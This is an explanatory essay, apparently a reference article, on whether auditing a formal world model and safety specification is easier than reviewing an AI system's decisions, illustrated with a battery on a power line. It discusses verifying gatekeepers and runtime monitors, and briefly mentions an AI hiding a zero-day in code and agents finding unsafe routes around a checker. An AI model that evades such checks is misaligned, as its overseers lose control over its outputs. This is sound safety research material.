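# Is a formal world model easier to audit than an AI system's judgment?

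## Auditing an AI's decisions and auditing the model that certifies them

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which a computer program checks a mathematical proof that an AI system's output is safe before people trust the output. The proof refers to an explicit description of the world in which the output will take effect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the approach and gave its general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

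Developers usually gain confidence in an AI system by testing it, hiring people to provoke failures, and reviewing a sample of its decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that these methods can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

When a proof certifies an AI's decisions, people have to inspect the description of the world and the statement of what counts as safe, rather than each decision. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme, that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that humans need to audit these carefully. Researchers disagree about whether that audit is easier than judging decisions or just moves the same judgment elsewhere, and the answer depends partly on how many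 outputs share one model.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

The approach has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the system, or a single output, meets the specification according to the world model. In the simplest case, the verifier is a program that checks a proof, and an output that passes is a *certified output*.

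Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. Write S for the possible states of the world, A for the AI's possible actions and O for what it can observe. A world model is then a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

which takes the present state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the AI picks its actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permissible range. The calculation uses m throughout and never the world itself. If m is wrong, a flawless proof can certify a dangerous output.

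The definition therefore requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, but no proof within the model can establish that it does.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on the term "world model" and describes world models as internal simulators that learn how an environment behaves. Most AI researchers now use the term in this sense rather than for a formal model, and the simulators are usually neural networks. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such networks, whose contents are stored in numerical weights that nobody can inspect or edit, with readable programs that use named variables such as counts and prices. Auditing the model itself requires one written as a readable program.

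### Which levels depend on human audit

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. One kind they rank, a "probabilistic causal model", specifies which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities.

| Level | World model | What people inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the AI's implementation | Nothing |
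| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Nothing inside it |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Its agreement with specific human-made models |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made | **Everything: human domain experts audit the model in full** |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The proof takes over much of the experts' work |
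| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Only the specification |

Level 3 requires human audit by definition. Levels 4 and 5 seem to avoid it, but only in limited cases. Level 4 relies on physics, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone does not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to supply. Level 5 requires claims that hold in every possible world, and few useful claims about a particular machine do. The paper also credits hand-built engineering models with level 4 or 5, which looks generous because, by its own wording, an engineer's formula reaches level 4 only with a proof that connects it to the physics.

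The scale for specifications has eight steps.

| Level | Safety specification | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of judges | **Judge the system itself** |
| 2 | A natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets | Read the text, but not the interpretation |
| 3 | Formal rules for a few tractable properties | Write the rules by hand |
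| 4 | Formal logic whose human concepts come from neural networks | Read the logic, but not the networks |
| 5 | An AI-written specification assembled from parts | **Audit every part** |
| 6 | Formal rules for comprehensive properties | Write the rules by hand |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Left open |

Levels 1 and 5 both depend on human judgment, but people judge a system's behavior at level 1 and a document at level 5. The proposal assumes that judging the document is better.

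### A battery on a power line

In a hypothetical example, a large battery feeds into a power line. Each evening, an AI system proposes a schedule for how fast the battery will charge or discharge in each hour of the next day. The schedule changes the current in the line, which heats the wire. A wire that gets too hot sags or suffers damage.

The specification is one sentence: in every hour, the line's temperature must not exceed 75 °C. The world model is one formula:

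line temperature = air temperature + 40 × (current ÷ 1,000 amperes)²

The air temperature comes from a weather forecast. With air at 30 °C and a current of 1,000 amperes, the formula gives 70 °C, and the hour passes. With air at 38 °C, the same current gives 78 °C, and the hour fails. The verifier repeats this calculation for all 24 hours and certifies the schedule only if every hour passes.

The figures are made up, but the task resembles real work. In *Two-Stage Optimization for Dynamic Line Rating and Energy Storage Deployment*, Tiwari, Sherpa and colleagues (2026) computed charging and discharging schedules for two batteries in a simulated grid whose line limits changed with the weather. American rules already provide for hourly line limits. The federal energy regulator's order, *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (FERC, 2022), defines an "ambient-adjusted rating" as one that applies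 for at most an hour and reflects an up-to-date forecast of air temperature. The British programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA), lists energy grid balancing among its target domains, although the programme has since turned its applied work towards cybersecurity.

Engineers use a fuller formula. *Integrating Conductor Health into Dynamic Line Rating and Unit Commitment under Uncertainty* (Roh and Kim, 2025) starts from a heat balance, in which the heat a wire loses to moving air and by radiation equals the heat it gains from sunlight and its own current. The invented formula combines wind, sunlight and the properties of the wire into the single number 40.

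### Two ways to review it

In a *sampling audit*, a reviewer checks a selection of the AI's actual decisions and uses them to draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose the reviewer draws 20 of last year's 365 schedules, which contain 480 hourly decisions. For each hour, the reviewer compares the planned current with the forecast and with the temperature that a sensor on the line recorded, and asks whether an experienced operator would have approved the plan. The reviewer can do this without knowing that the formula exists. The findings cover 20 schedules directly and the other 345 only by inference. If no heatwave fell on the chosen days, the reviewer has learned little about how the AI behaves in one.

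In a *structural audit*, the reviewer reads the formula and the specification instead of the schedules. The reviewer first checks for missing variables. The formula contains current and air temperature but not wind or sunlight. If the number 40 stands in for them, somebody chose a wind speed to arrive at it, and the reviewer wants to know which. Next, the reviewer checks how the formula handles time. It gives the temperature at which the wire settles, but Roh and Kim use a figure of about 42 minutes for a conductor to reach 95% of that temperature. Using the settled temperature is therefore defensible for hourly schedules, but it would misstate the wire's temperature in a schedule with five-minute steps.

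These are *modelling assumptions*, choices about what to include, in how much detail and with what values. The mathematics does not determine them, and standards do not remove them. The engineering body IEEE (2023) publishes a standard method for calculating a line's temperature from its current and the weather, but the standard does not recommend weather conditions or wire properties for setting the line's limit. Two competent engineers can therefore follow it and use different numbers where the example has 40.

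The structural reviewer's correct findings about this formula hold for every schedule that the verifier certifies with it, but a fault that the reviewer misses also carries over to all of those schedules, which makes it a *shared error*.

### Three jobs that people run together

When people talk about "verifying" an AI system, they usually mean three separate jobs: verification, validation and the treatment of uncertainty. Engineers who build simulations have long distinguished between them, and NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) has a section on each.

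Checking the proof is mechanical, and for the battery it takes 24 short sums. Finding a proof for a complicated system may take enormous computing power, but checking it still takes little. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checker, so people need to understand that code but don't need to read the proof. Ammann's programme relies on the same difference in effort, using AI for the search and a small, trusted checker for the result. Dalrymple and colleagues also include weaker verifiers in their scale, which runs from no quantitative guarantee (level 0) through ad hoc testing (level 1) to a proof short enough for a human to follow (level 10). They want level 8 or above for strong guarantees.

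Validating the specification means checking whether it matches what people meant. The battery's specification limits the temperature "in every hour". Suppose the engineers wanted the wire never to exceed 75 °C, but the software averages the temperature over the hour. Half an hour at 70 °C and half an hour at 80 °C then passes. A proof checker won't catch this, because the output satisfies the specification as written. Loose wording does more harm when an AI optimizes hard. If the engineers thought of 75 °C as a limit for rare peaks, an AI rewarded for moving as much power as possible may keep the wire at 74.9 °C all summer. Formal notation doesn't guarantee that readers will notice such problems. *STL* (2023) concludes from tests on people that specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, are not inherently interpretable.

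Validating the world model means checking whether the formula matches the line. Software can help with part of this. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) lists mechanical checks that researchers apply to AI-written models, such as whether the model is well formed, its probabilities add up to one and its states are reachable. A model can pass all of these checks and still be false. For example, Schwoebel and colleagues' system accepts an AI-written model if the code runs and breaks none of the rules declared to hold in every state. When a small language model wrote the code, the system accepted every program, but none reproduced the intended behaviour exactly. Schwoebel and colleagues point out that "verified" means consistent with the declared rules, not equal to the true dynamics.

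An auditor can at least check the battery model against a thermometer. Many models have no such reference, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* criticizes existing measures for assuming one even where the correct model is indeterminate. Where measurements exist, a *runtime monitor* can keep comparing them with the model's predictions during operation. If the sensor reads 78 °C when the formula gives 70 °C, the monitor stops the schedule and a simple backup rule takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this arrangement, which can catch errors that the audit missed, provided the sensor measures the right thing and the backup acts in time.

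### Models that err on the safe side

A reviewer cannot find one exact number for the battery's formula, because the right number changes with the wind. Suppose it is 40 in a typical breeze but ranges from 30 in a good wind to 50 in nearly still air, and that the forecast air temperature can be off by 3 °C in either direction.

Suppose the forecast for an hour is 30 °C and the planned current is 1,000 amperes. The original formula gives a wire temperature of 70 °C, and the verifier certifies the hour. If the afternoon is still and 3 °C warmer than forecast, the wire reaches 33 + 50 = 83 °C.

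The new model replaces the single values with ranges. It allows any air temperature from 27 to 33 °C and any heating number from 30 to 50, so for the same hour it allows any line temperature from 57 to 83 °C. The verifier rejects the hour because it cannot show that all of these line temperatures stay within the limit. The largest current it will certify at this forecast is about 916 amperes, since 33 + 50 × 0.916² is just under 75 °C.

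The second model is a *sound overapproximation*, which means it allows at least everything the real line can do. If everything the model allows is safe, then the real line's behaviour is safe too. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this property wherever it is feasible, and they also apply it to people. Nobody can write a readable and accurate model of a human being, so the model lists things a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the output is safe whichever of them happens.

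This makes the reviewer's question easier to answer. The reviewer only has to judge whether the heating number ever leaves the range from 30 to 50, not what its exact value is. That still requires knowing the conditions along the actual line. If one stretch runs through a sheltered valley where the number reaches 55, then 916 amperes can heat the wire to 79 °C, despite a valid proof that it will not. Widening the range would cover that stretch, but it can't account for a mechanism missing from the model.

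In a real approximation of this kind, Roh and Kim replace the upward-bending curve that relates current to wire temperature with a straight line. The line overestimates the temperature by at most 1.92% between 100% and 150% of the rated current. A straight line that crosses such a curve at two points lies above it between those points and below it elsewhere, so a reviewer has to check the range as well as the formula. Roh and Kim also tested the curve's shape over wide ranges of current, wind, air temperature and sunlight, and found that it bends downwards only in conditions beyond the wire's safe operation.

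On a windy day with an accurate forecast, the invented line could carry about 1,220 amperes, so a cautious limit of 916 wastes a quarter of its capacity. On real lines the waste can be far larger. Roh and Kim note that traditional fixed limits assume something like air at 40 °C and a wind of half a metre per second. *Enhancing the German Transmission Grid Through Dynamic Line Rating* (2022) calculates that a line can carry four to five times as much in cold air and a strong crosswind as it can under such conservative conditions. Grid operators therefore have a reason to narrow the ranges, and each narrowing adds a modelling assumption to audit.

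When no safe range is available, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest quantifying the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an hourly error rate of one in a thousand, the battery's daily schedule stays safe with probability at least 97.6%. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that lower bound falls to about 0.02%. The line may well be much safer than that, but the proof can't show it.

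### What "easier" can mean

Calling a structural audit easier than a sampling audit can mean that it takes *fewer expert hours*. One engineer might read the battery's formula and specification in a day, while reviewing every hourly decision in a year would take weeks.

It can also mean *a higher chance of finding a fault* that is there. In the battery example, either kind of reviewer could have the better chance. A structural reviewer may never think of the sheltered valley, while a sampling reviewer who happens to draw a still, hot afternoon will see 83 °C in the sensor's log. But if last summer was mild, the log won't show the fault, and a reviewer who asks where the number 40 came from is more likely to find it.

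A third meaning of "easier" is that the audit requires less expertise. An experienced operator can recognize a reckless schedule without algebra. A reviewer judging the heating number needs to understand heat transfer and, in more complex cases, formal notation.

Finally, an audit may give *more assurance for the same effort*, by supporting a stronger conclusion about the outputs nobody examined. A clean sample suggests that bad schedules are rare in weather like that on the sampled days. A clean structural audit, if the reviewer is right, covers every schedule the AI will ever propose, including those for weather that has not happened yet. But this broader conclusion is only as reliable as the reviewer's ability to notice a wrong number, because the same wrong number would affect the check on every schedule.

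## The argument that explicit models are easier to check, and the reply that the judgment only moves

The case for auditing a world model instead of an AI's decisions rests on four premises:

1. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model puts those assumptions in writing.
2. People can check a large model part by part.
3. Different people, including people who distrust each other, can inspect the same text.
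4. The model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it allows everything that can really happen.

Critics accept much of this but doubt that it makes the reviewer's job easier. They argue that somebody still has to judge whether the model fits the world, which is the kind of judgment people wanted the proof to spare them.

### What a written model gives a reviewer

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. In their example, an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in, and the developers conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion assumes other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test, but people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The developers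 can run the test without writing this assumption down. A formal model of traffic has to represent the other drivers, perhaps as a range of speeds and following distances, and a reviewer can object that the range is too narrow.

This helps only with the assumptions that somebody wrote down. The battery formula includes air temperature and current, but the assumption that nothing else matters doesn't appear in it. A reviewer needs outside knowledge to notice that wind is missing. An operator who would object at once to a heavy schedule for a still August evening may have no opinion about the number 40. Writing assumptions down makes some faults easier to find, but it also removes the concrete situation that would have reminded a reviewer of others.

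The premise about parts has a similar limit. The battery model splits naturally into a weather forecast, a formula for the wire and a description of how the battery responds to commands. A meteorologist, a line engineer and a battery engineer can each check one part. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general method of breaking a claim about the whole system into smaller claims about its components and proving those separately. Ammann's programme aims to find a common mathematical language for joining quite different kinds of model, such as differential equations and circuit diagrams. It also aims to create a database in which adding a fact doesn't require rechecking everything already there.

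Checking each part of a model separately can miss errors in how the parts fit together. Suppose the meteorologist confirms that the forecast is right to within 3 °C at the airport thermometer, and the line engineer confirms that the wire formula works for air within 3 °C of the forecast. Both are correct. But if the line crosses a valley where the air can be 6 °C warmer than the forecast, the certified current of 916 amperes can heat the wire to 78 °C, which is 3 °C over the limit. Engineers can write a contract for each connection between parts, stating what one part guarantees and the next part relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many AI components have no formal specification on which to base such a contract. They point to techniques that infer the missing contracts automatically, which gives the reviewer more text to audit.

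Joins also exist between software and the hardware that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. As one remedy, they describe a hierarchy of components with proofs that extend down to the sensors and chips.

Different people can inspect the same text. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with other dangerous industries, where a developer has to state every assumption behind a risk estimate and a regulator can challenge each one. They expect the same openness to help rival parties cooperate, as mutual checks helped states ratify nuclear treaties. Two reviewers could also read the same twenty battery schedules, but an objection to the model is both specific and general. "This range should reach 55" applies to every schedule, while "this schedule looks reckless" doesn't identify which other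 schedules are reckless.

Ammann names two problems that sharing a text doesn't solve. Someone who receives a proof from another organization needs a good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Specifications also contain choices about acceptable risk, which the people affected may want to dispute even if an engineer has written them clearly. Both are among the programme's open research problems.

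### The links that no proof supplies

The critics' argument is easiest to see with four sets. Let W be everything that can really happen after an AI's output takes effect, M everything the world model allows, G everything the specification accepts, and H everything that is in fact harmless. People want to know that W lies inside H. The argument for this is a chain:

W ⊆ M ⊆ G ⊆ H

The verifier proves that everything the model allows meets the specification (M ⊆ G). People have to judge whether the model covers the world (W ⊆ M) and whether the specification excludes every harm (G ⊆ H), because the verifier cannot prove either.

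In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular program for testing software, does not oppose formal verification itself but thinks that many papers claim too much. The talk distinguishes the general properties people want, the specification of a system, its implementation and reality. Hatfield-Dodds sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them, and a proof closes only one of those gaps.

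A more serious objection is that the judgment also becomes harder when it moves to the model. Someone reviewing a single battery schedule asks whether the plan was right for one evening's weather and load, while someone auditing the model has to be confident that it covers every evening that could occur, including evenings unlike any on record. If the model leaves out even one possibility, a guarantee based on it no longer holds.

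An AI that optimizes makes this worse, because its search tends to lead it to the model's faults. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgments well in normal conditions but stop matching them once an AI optimizes against it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is a strong planner. The reviewer has to look for the situations that a capable optimizer would find, which often aren't the first that come to mind.

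Supporters see the same generality as the main advantage. *A list of core AI safety problems* argues that only a statement about all situations can rule out failures in situations nobody has tested. That is correct, but the statement depends on an equally broad human judgment that the model covers all those situations.

A general rule can be easier to judge than a particular case, however. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are far simpler than a strategy for playing well. A beginner can confirm in a minute that a program lets bishops move only diagonally, while judging whether a particular bishop move was wise may take a grandmaster. They use the example to compare world models with another approach to safety, making the AI's own decision rule readable, but the example also applies to human review. Reviewing the rules is useful when they are short but the consequences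 they produce for a decision are long and tangled.

Chess is a favourable example because its rules cannot be false. People invented them, and a program that follows them is playing chess. Rules for how a hot wire or a crowded road behaves describe something that exists independently of them, so a reviewer may understand every symbol and still not know whether the rules are true. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves leave open whether readable world models or readable decision rules are easier to build, calling it an empirical question to be settled domain by domain.

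Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers model threats directly, by listing the dangers and explaining why each would or wouldn't materialize. This avoids the work of formal notation, but researchers still have to make a judgment about all situations. A list of threats can also be incomplete, and nothing connects it mechanically to the AI's future outputs. If a team can write its list formally with reasonable effort, the formal version is more useful because it can be mechanically checked against those outputs. The disagreement is about how often teams can do this.

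AI systems could help with the audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to propose and criticize specifications, and to produce cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. Ammann's programme likewise funds tools that bring up edge cases and hidden assumptions. A reviewer can check such a case without trusting the AI that found it. But when an AI reports that it found no problems, the reviewer has to trust that it searched well and honestly, so the audit again depends on a judgment about an AI. Ammann lists how much the programme can use help from AI agents as an open question, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

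### Symbols, living things and missing data

Critics have raised three further objections, each about a different reason why the model may fail to cover the world.

One objection is that proofs are about symbols, so a theorem about a formula for a wire doesn't prove anything about the wire itself, however much computing power is used. Defenders answer that a model has to be inclusive, not exact. If the wire's real temperature always falls within the range the model allows, a result about the whole range also holds for the wire. This answer is valid, but the reviewer has to supply the link W ⊆ M, which here means that the temperature always stays within that range.

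The next objection is that the most worrying dangers are too complex to model. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal about DNA synthesis machines by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors. As Hatfield-Dodds describes it, the proposal would require these machines to verify formally that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

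Defenders reply that they meant something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". A board of biologists could approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes only sequences on the list. That proof is feasible because it involves no biology. The biological judgment moves to the board's choice of sequences, as critics predict, but the move is still worthwhile because the board decides in advance, without an AI pressing for an answer, and its list works for every machine. The drawback is that a researcher with a useful new sequence has to wait for the board.

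The same paper's examples also include the more ambitious version, a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a bound. Here the critics have the stronger argument for now. Defenders have suggested a deliberately crude model that would reject any viral sequence whose proteins might help it enter a human cell, though it would also reject some gene therapies. A reviewer could understand this rule, but it would not cover a sequence that codes for a toxin. The link G ⊆ H would therefore need further rules, and somebody would have to judge when the list is complete.

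The remaining objection is that even a perfect theory of the body needs measurements of an actual body to start from, and for most serious threats nobody has them. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that people must infer such facts cautiously from observation. *A list of core AI safety problems* concedes that nobody will have enough information to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, and aims instead for guaranteed limits on the probability that one will.

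This matters less if something other than measurement limits the missing quantity. Nobody measures the wind along every metre of a power line, but a hot wire loses heat by radiation even in still air, so engineers can calculate a ceiling on its heating. The model can use that ceiling and ignore the wind. No comparable law limits what a stranger may do after reading a message.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to doubts about complexity. The AI systems that people fear most are assumed to carry out complicated plans reliably in the real world. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they reason, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that such a model can exist, for example in the numerical weights of a neural network. It doesn't show that anyone can write the model in a form that a human expert can audit, which the case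 for structural audits requires.

### Models too cautious to use

The chain W ⊆ M ⊆ G ⊆ H involves a trade-off. A reviewer who doubts that M covers the world can ask for a larger M, and one who doubts that G excludes every harm can ask for a smaller G. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss specifications that are smaller in this sense because they are stricter than safety requires, such as a rule that the AI must have no incentive to influence the outside world. Either change makes the audit easier but makes the middle link, M ⊆ G, harder to prove, because there are more possible outcomes to fit within G or less room in G for them. Taken far enough, these changes produce a model that is easy to approve but can't be used to certify anything.

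In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic argues that this is where the approach will usually end up. The critic's example is an AI that writes software and might hide a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone knows to fix it. A world model that cannot tell flawed code from safe code must treat all code as possibly flawed, so no code ever runs. The critic argues that a model that can tell them apart probably needs almost as much intelligence as the AI that wrote the code, so being cautious saves very little work.

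A defender in the same discussion answers that the model has to predict only the variables in the specification. Cryptographers prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it, and engineers prove that a bridge withstands an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. The critic replies that almost anything in the world can indirectly influence a safety variable, and that people can verify protocols and bridges with existing tools. The test is whether a purpose-built world model would let them verify something interesting that they can't verify today. The defender suggests a detailed model of the human body, which nobody has yet built, that could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow.

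The example of the flawed code is weaker than the critic suggests. A gatekeeper can require the AI to write its program in a style that permits a proof, and reject any program that arrives without one, so it doesn't have to sort all programs into safe and unsafe. It will reject many safe programs, but this does no harm if the AI can produce another safe program that does the same job. A cautious model is useless only if it rejects every adequate output. The critic also grants that formal checks on code can improve safety.

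Pérez-Acle (2026) makes the distinction precise with a theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A gatekeeper uses a finite rulebook to decide from a program's code whether the program may run, and must support every approval with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such rulebook can approve every safe program and no unsafe ones.

A program could search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians had not settled the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote. Every mathematical puzzle of this form yields a similar program. A rulebook that approved all the safe programs and no unsafe ones could be used to determine whether any given computation runs forever, which Alan Turing showed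 no procedure can do. Lengthening the rulebook would not fix this, because every sound rulebook of n bits omits some safe program of about n bits.

So a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones. But Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that this problem comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. A gatekeeper can still guarantee a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, which is a weaker but more useful guarantee.

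The theorem concerns only what a program will do in a fixed environment with fixed rules. The battery model, by contrast, wastes capacity because nobody knows the wind in advance. Only better knowledge of the line will recover that capacity, so restricting how the AI writes its schedules won't help.

### A closed engineered system

All four premises hold reasonably well for the battery and its power line. The important quantities are few and have names. Specialists can divide the model among themselves, and two companies can argue about the same range of heating numbers. Physics limits the reviewers' uncertainty. The inclusive model still certifies 916 amperes on a day when the real line could carry about 1,220, so some capacity is lost, but the battery remains usable.

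Engineers can also make an assumption true. If the model assumes that the current never exceeds 1,000 amperes, they can install a breaker that trips at 1,000. The reviewer then inspects the breaker, which is easier than predicting everything that might drive the current up.

Ammann's programme has moved towards systems of this kind, though not because anyone tested the audit and found it inadequate. The original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's directors hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind verifying gatekeepers. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. First, AI has progressed faster than the planners expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialized AI systems to building tools for modelling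 and proof. Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA, the British government research agency that funds the programme, had explained the first step in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, who then directed the programme. Dalrymple had come to expect that no team would qualify for the main machine-learning grant, because general AI systems would soon have the needed skills anyway. According to the interview, the programme had designed its tools mainly to give assurance about the control of physical systems, and now intended them to support "mathematical assurance and auditability" in many fields. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids,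 water systems and air traffic control.

Neither reason for the change bears on whether people can audit a world model. But the change does mean that the programme's first results will come from a field where that question is relatively easy. Much of the relevant "world" in cybersecurity is other software, which has an exact description. People mainly have to judge the threat model, a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. Dalrymple and colleagues include such a list in the world model for their example of translating programs from one language to another. A reviewer can read it in an afternoon, but the attacks through hardware show that a short list can leave out the ability an attack depends on.

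### A system with people in it

Suppose the same power line also supplies 2,000 homes, each of which can add up to half an ampere to the current. How should the model describe the residents?

Dalrymple and colleagues observe that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. The modeller therefore lists everything the residents might do, rather than predicting what they will do. Each may use anything from nothing to half an ampere, and no reviewer would dispute that range. But the homes could then draw 1,000 amperes together, more than the 916 that the model can certify on a day with a forecast of 30 °C. The verifier therefore has to reject every schedule, even one that leaves the battery idle.

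Somebody must narrow the list to get a usable answer. Suppose each home has a 30% chance of drawing its full half ampere on an ordinary evening, independently of the others. The expected total is 300 amperes, and the chance of exceeding 400 is less than one in a billion billion. The modeller therefore assumes a maximum of 400 amperes, which leaves 516 for the battery.

Then the electricity company introduces a cheap rate from eleven at night, and 1,200 households set their car chargers to start at eleven. The chargers draw 600 amperes, which with the battery's 516 brings the line to 1,116. The wire reaches about 80 °C, even in an ordinary breeze and with a perfect forecast. The 400 was calculated correctly, but from the false assumption that households act independently. A line engineer has no special competence to judge that assumption, because it concerns how people respond to prices.

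The premise that a model need only be inclusive fails here. The inclusive model is easy to audit but useless, and making it useful requires a prediction about people. Anyone can still read both versions and inspect them part by part. Defenders of the approach partly concede this point, saying that it works better for large groups whose behaviour averages out than for problems that depend on what individuals do. But the car chargers show that even a large group's behaviour averages out only while nothing coordinates it.

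There are ways to reduce what the model has to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety for the whole system when its parts are hard to define formally. For a self-driving car, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly. On the power line, a switch that disconnects the battery whenever the total current exceeds 916 amperes would remove most of the need to predict what the residents will do. The homes could still overload the line on their own, but the AI's schedule would not add to the overload.

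The defender in the forum discussion proposes similarly modest specifications for AI systems themselves, such as that an AI never copies itself to another computer or never communicates outside a trusted channel. Checking these requires only a model of the computers. They also guarantee less than they seem to, because someone reads what comes through the trusted channel and may act on it.

Ammann suggests that, for epidemics, climate and national economies, verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check can show that two parts of an epidemic model assume different rates of contact between people, but not which rate is right.

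### Open-ended language

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves use the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice to show how hard a specification can be to write. Whether advice causes harm may depend on many facts about the recipient and the world. A rule against advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid this problem, but checking it would require reading the beliefs of a system whose workings nobody understands. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

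Each of the four premises fails at least in part. The sentence "the advice must not be harmful" is explicit, but the whole dispute is over what "harmful" covers. If a neural network decides that, a reviewer who can read the sentence still can't read the network. Checking in parts fails because ten answers that are harmless separately can together give instructions for something dangerous. Different people can inspect the same specification and disagree about what it forbids. A model that accounts for anything a reader might do will block every answer, because somebody could misuse any of them, even a train timetable.

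Defenders of the approach have conceded in public debate that it isn't promising for chatbots. The concession narrows the disagreement, but it also weakens their position. Part of their case for urgency is that general AI systems may soon be too dangerous to deal with directly, and many of the uses people want from such systems involve conversation.

AI agents are an intermediate case between the chatbot and the power line, because they take instructions in ordinary language but perform definite actions, such as changing a booking or deleting a file. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of attempts to specify, verify or enforce the safety of such agents' plans. The review found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks, and it identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions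 into a formal planning language, which states what each action requires and changes. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, although such translations usually follow the language's grammar. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer would still find the remaining errors hard to spot, because a well-formed translation with the wrong meaning looks like a correct one.

Dantas and colleagues also report a study of agents that carry out customer transactions. A checker blocked 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, and this one comes from a single study. It does fit the chain of sets, because the rules covered individual actions while the harm depended on the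 whole sequence. A reviewer could therefore have approved every rule and still approved the wrong specification.

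## The cost of one model audit spread over many outputs

Auditing a world model takes longer than judging one decision, so it saves labour only if many decisions rely on the same model. *Amortization* means spreading the work of one model audit over all the outputs certified with that model. Ammann wants the British programme's tools to let a small human team audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents, which is possible only if the team reads far less than the agents produce.

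### The break-even number

Let F be the cost of the first audit of the model and its specification, R the cost of each re-audit after a change, k the number of re-audits, and v the cost of putting one output through the verifier. Let c be the cost of having a person review one decision. For n outputs, the structural audit costs F + kR + nv, and reviewing every decision costs nc. The two are equal at

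n = (F + kR) ÷ (c − v)

Above that number of outputs the structural audit is cheaper. If v is as large as c, it never becomes cheaper.

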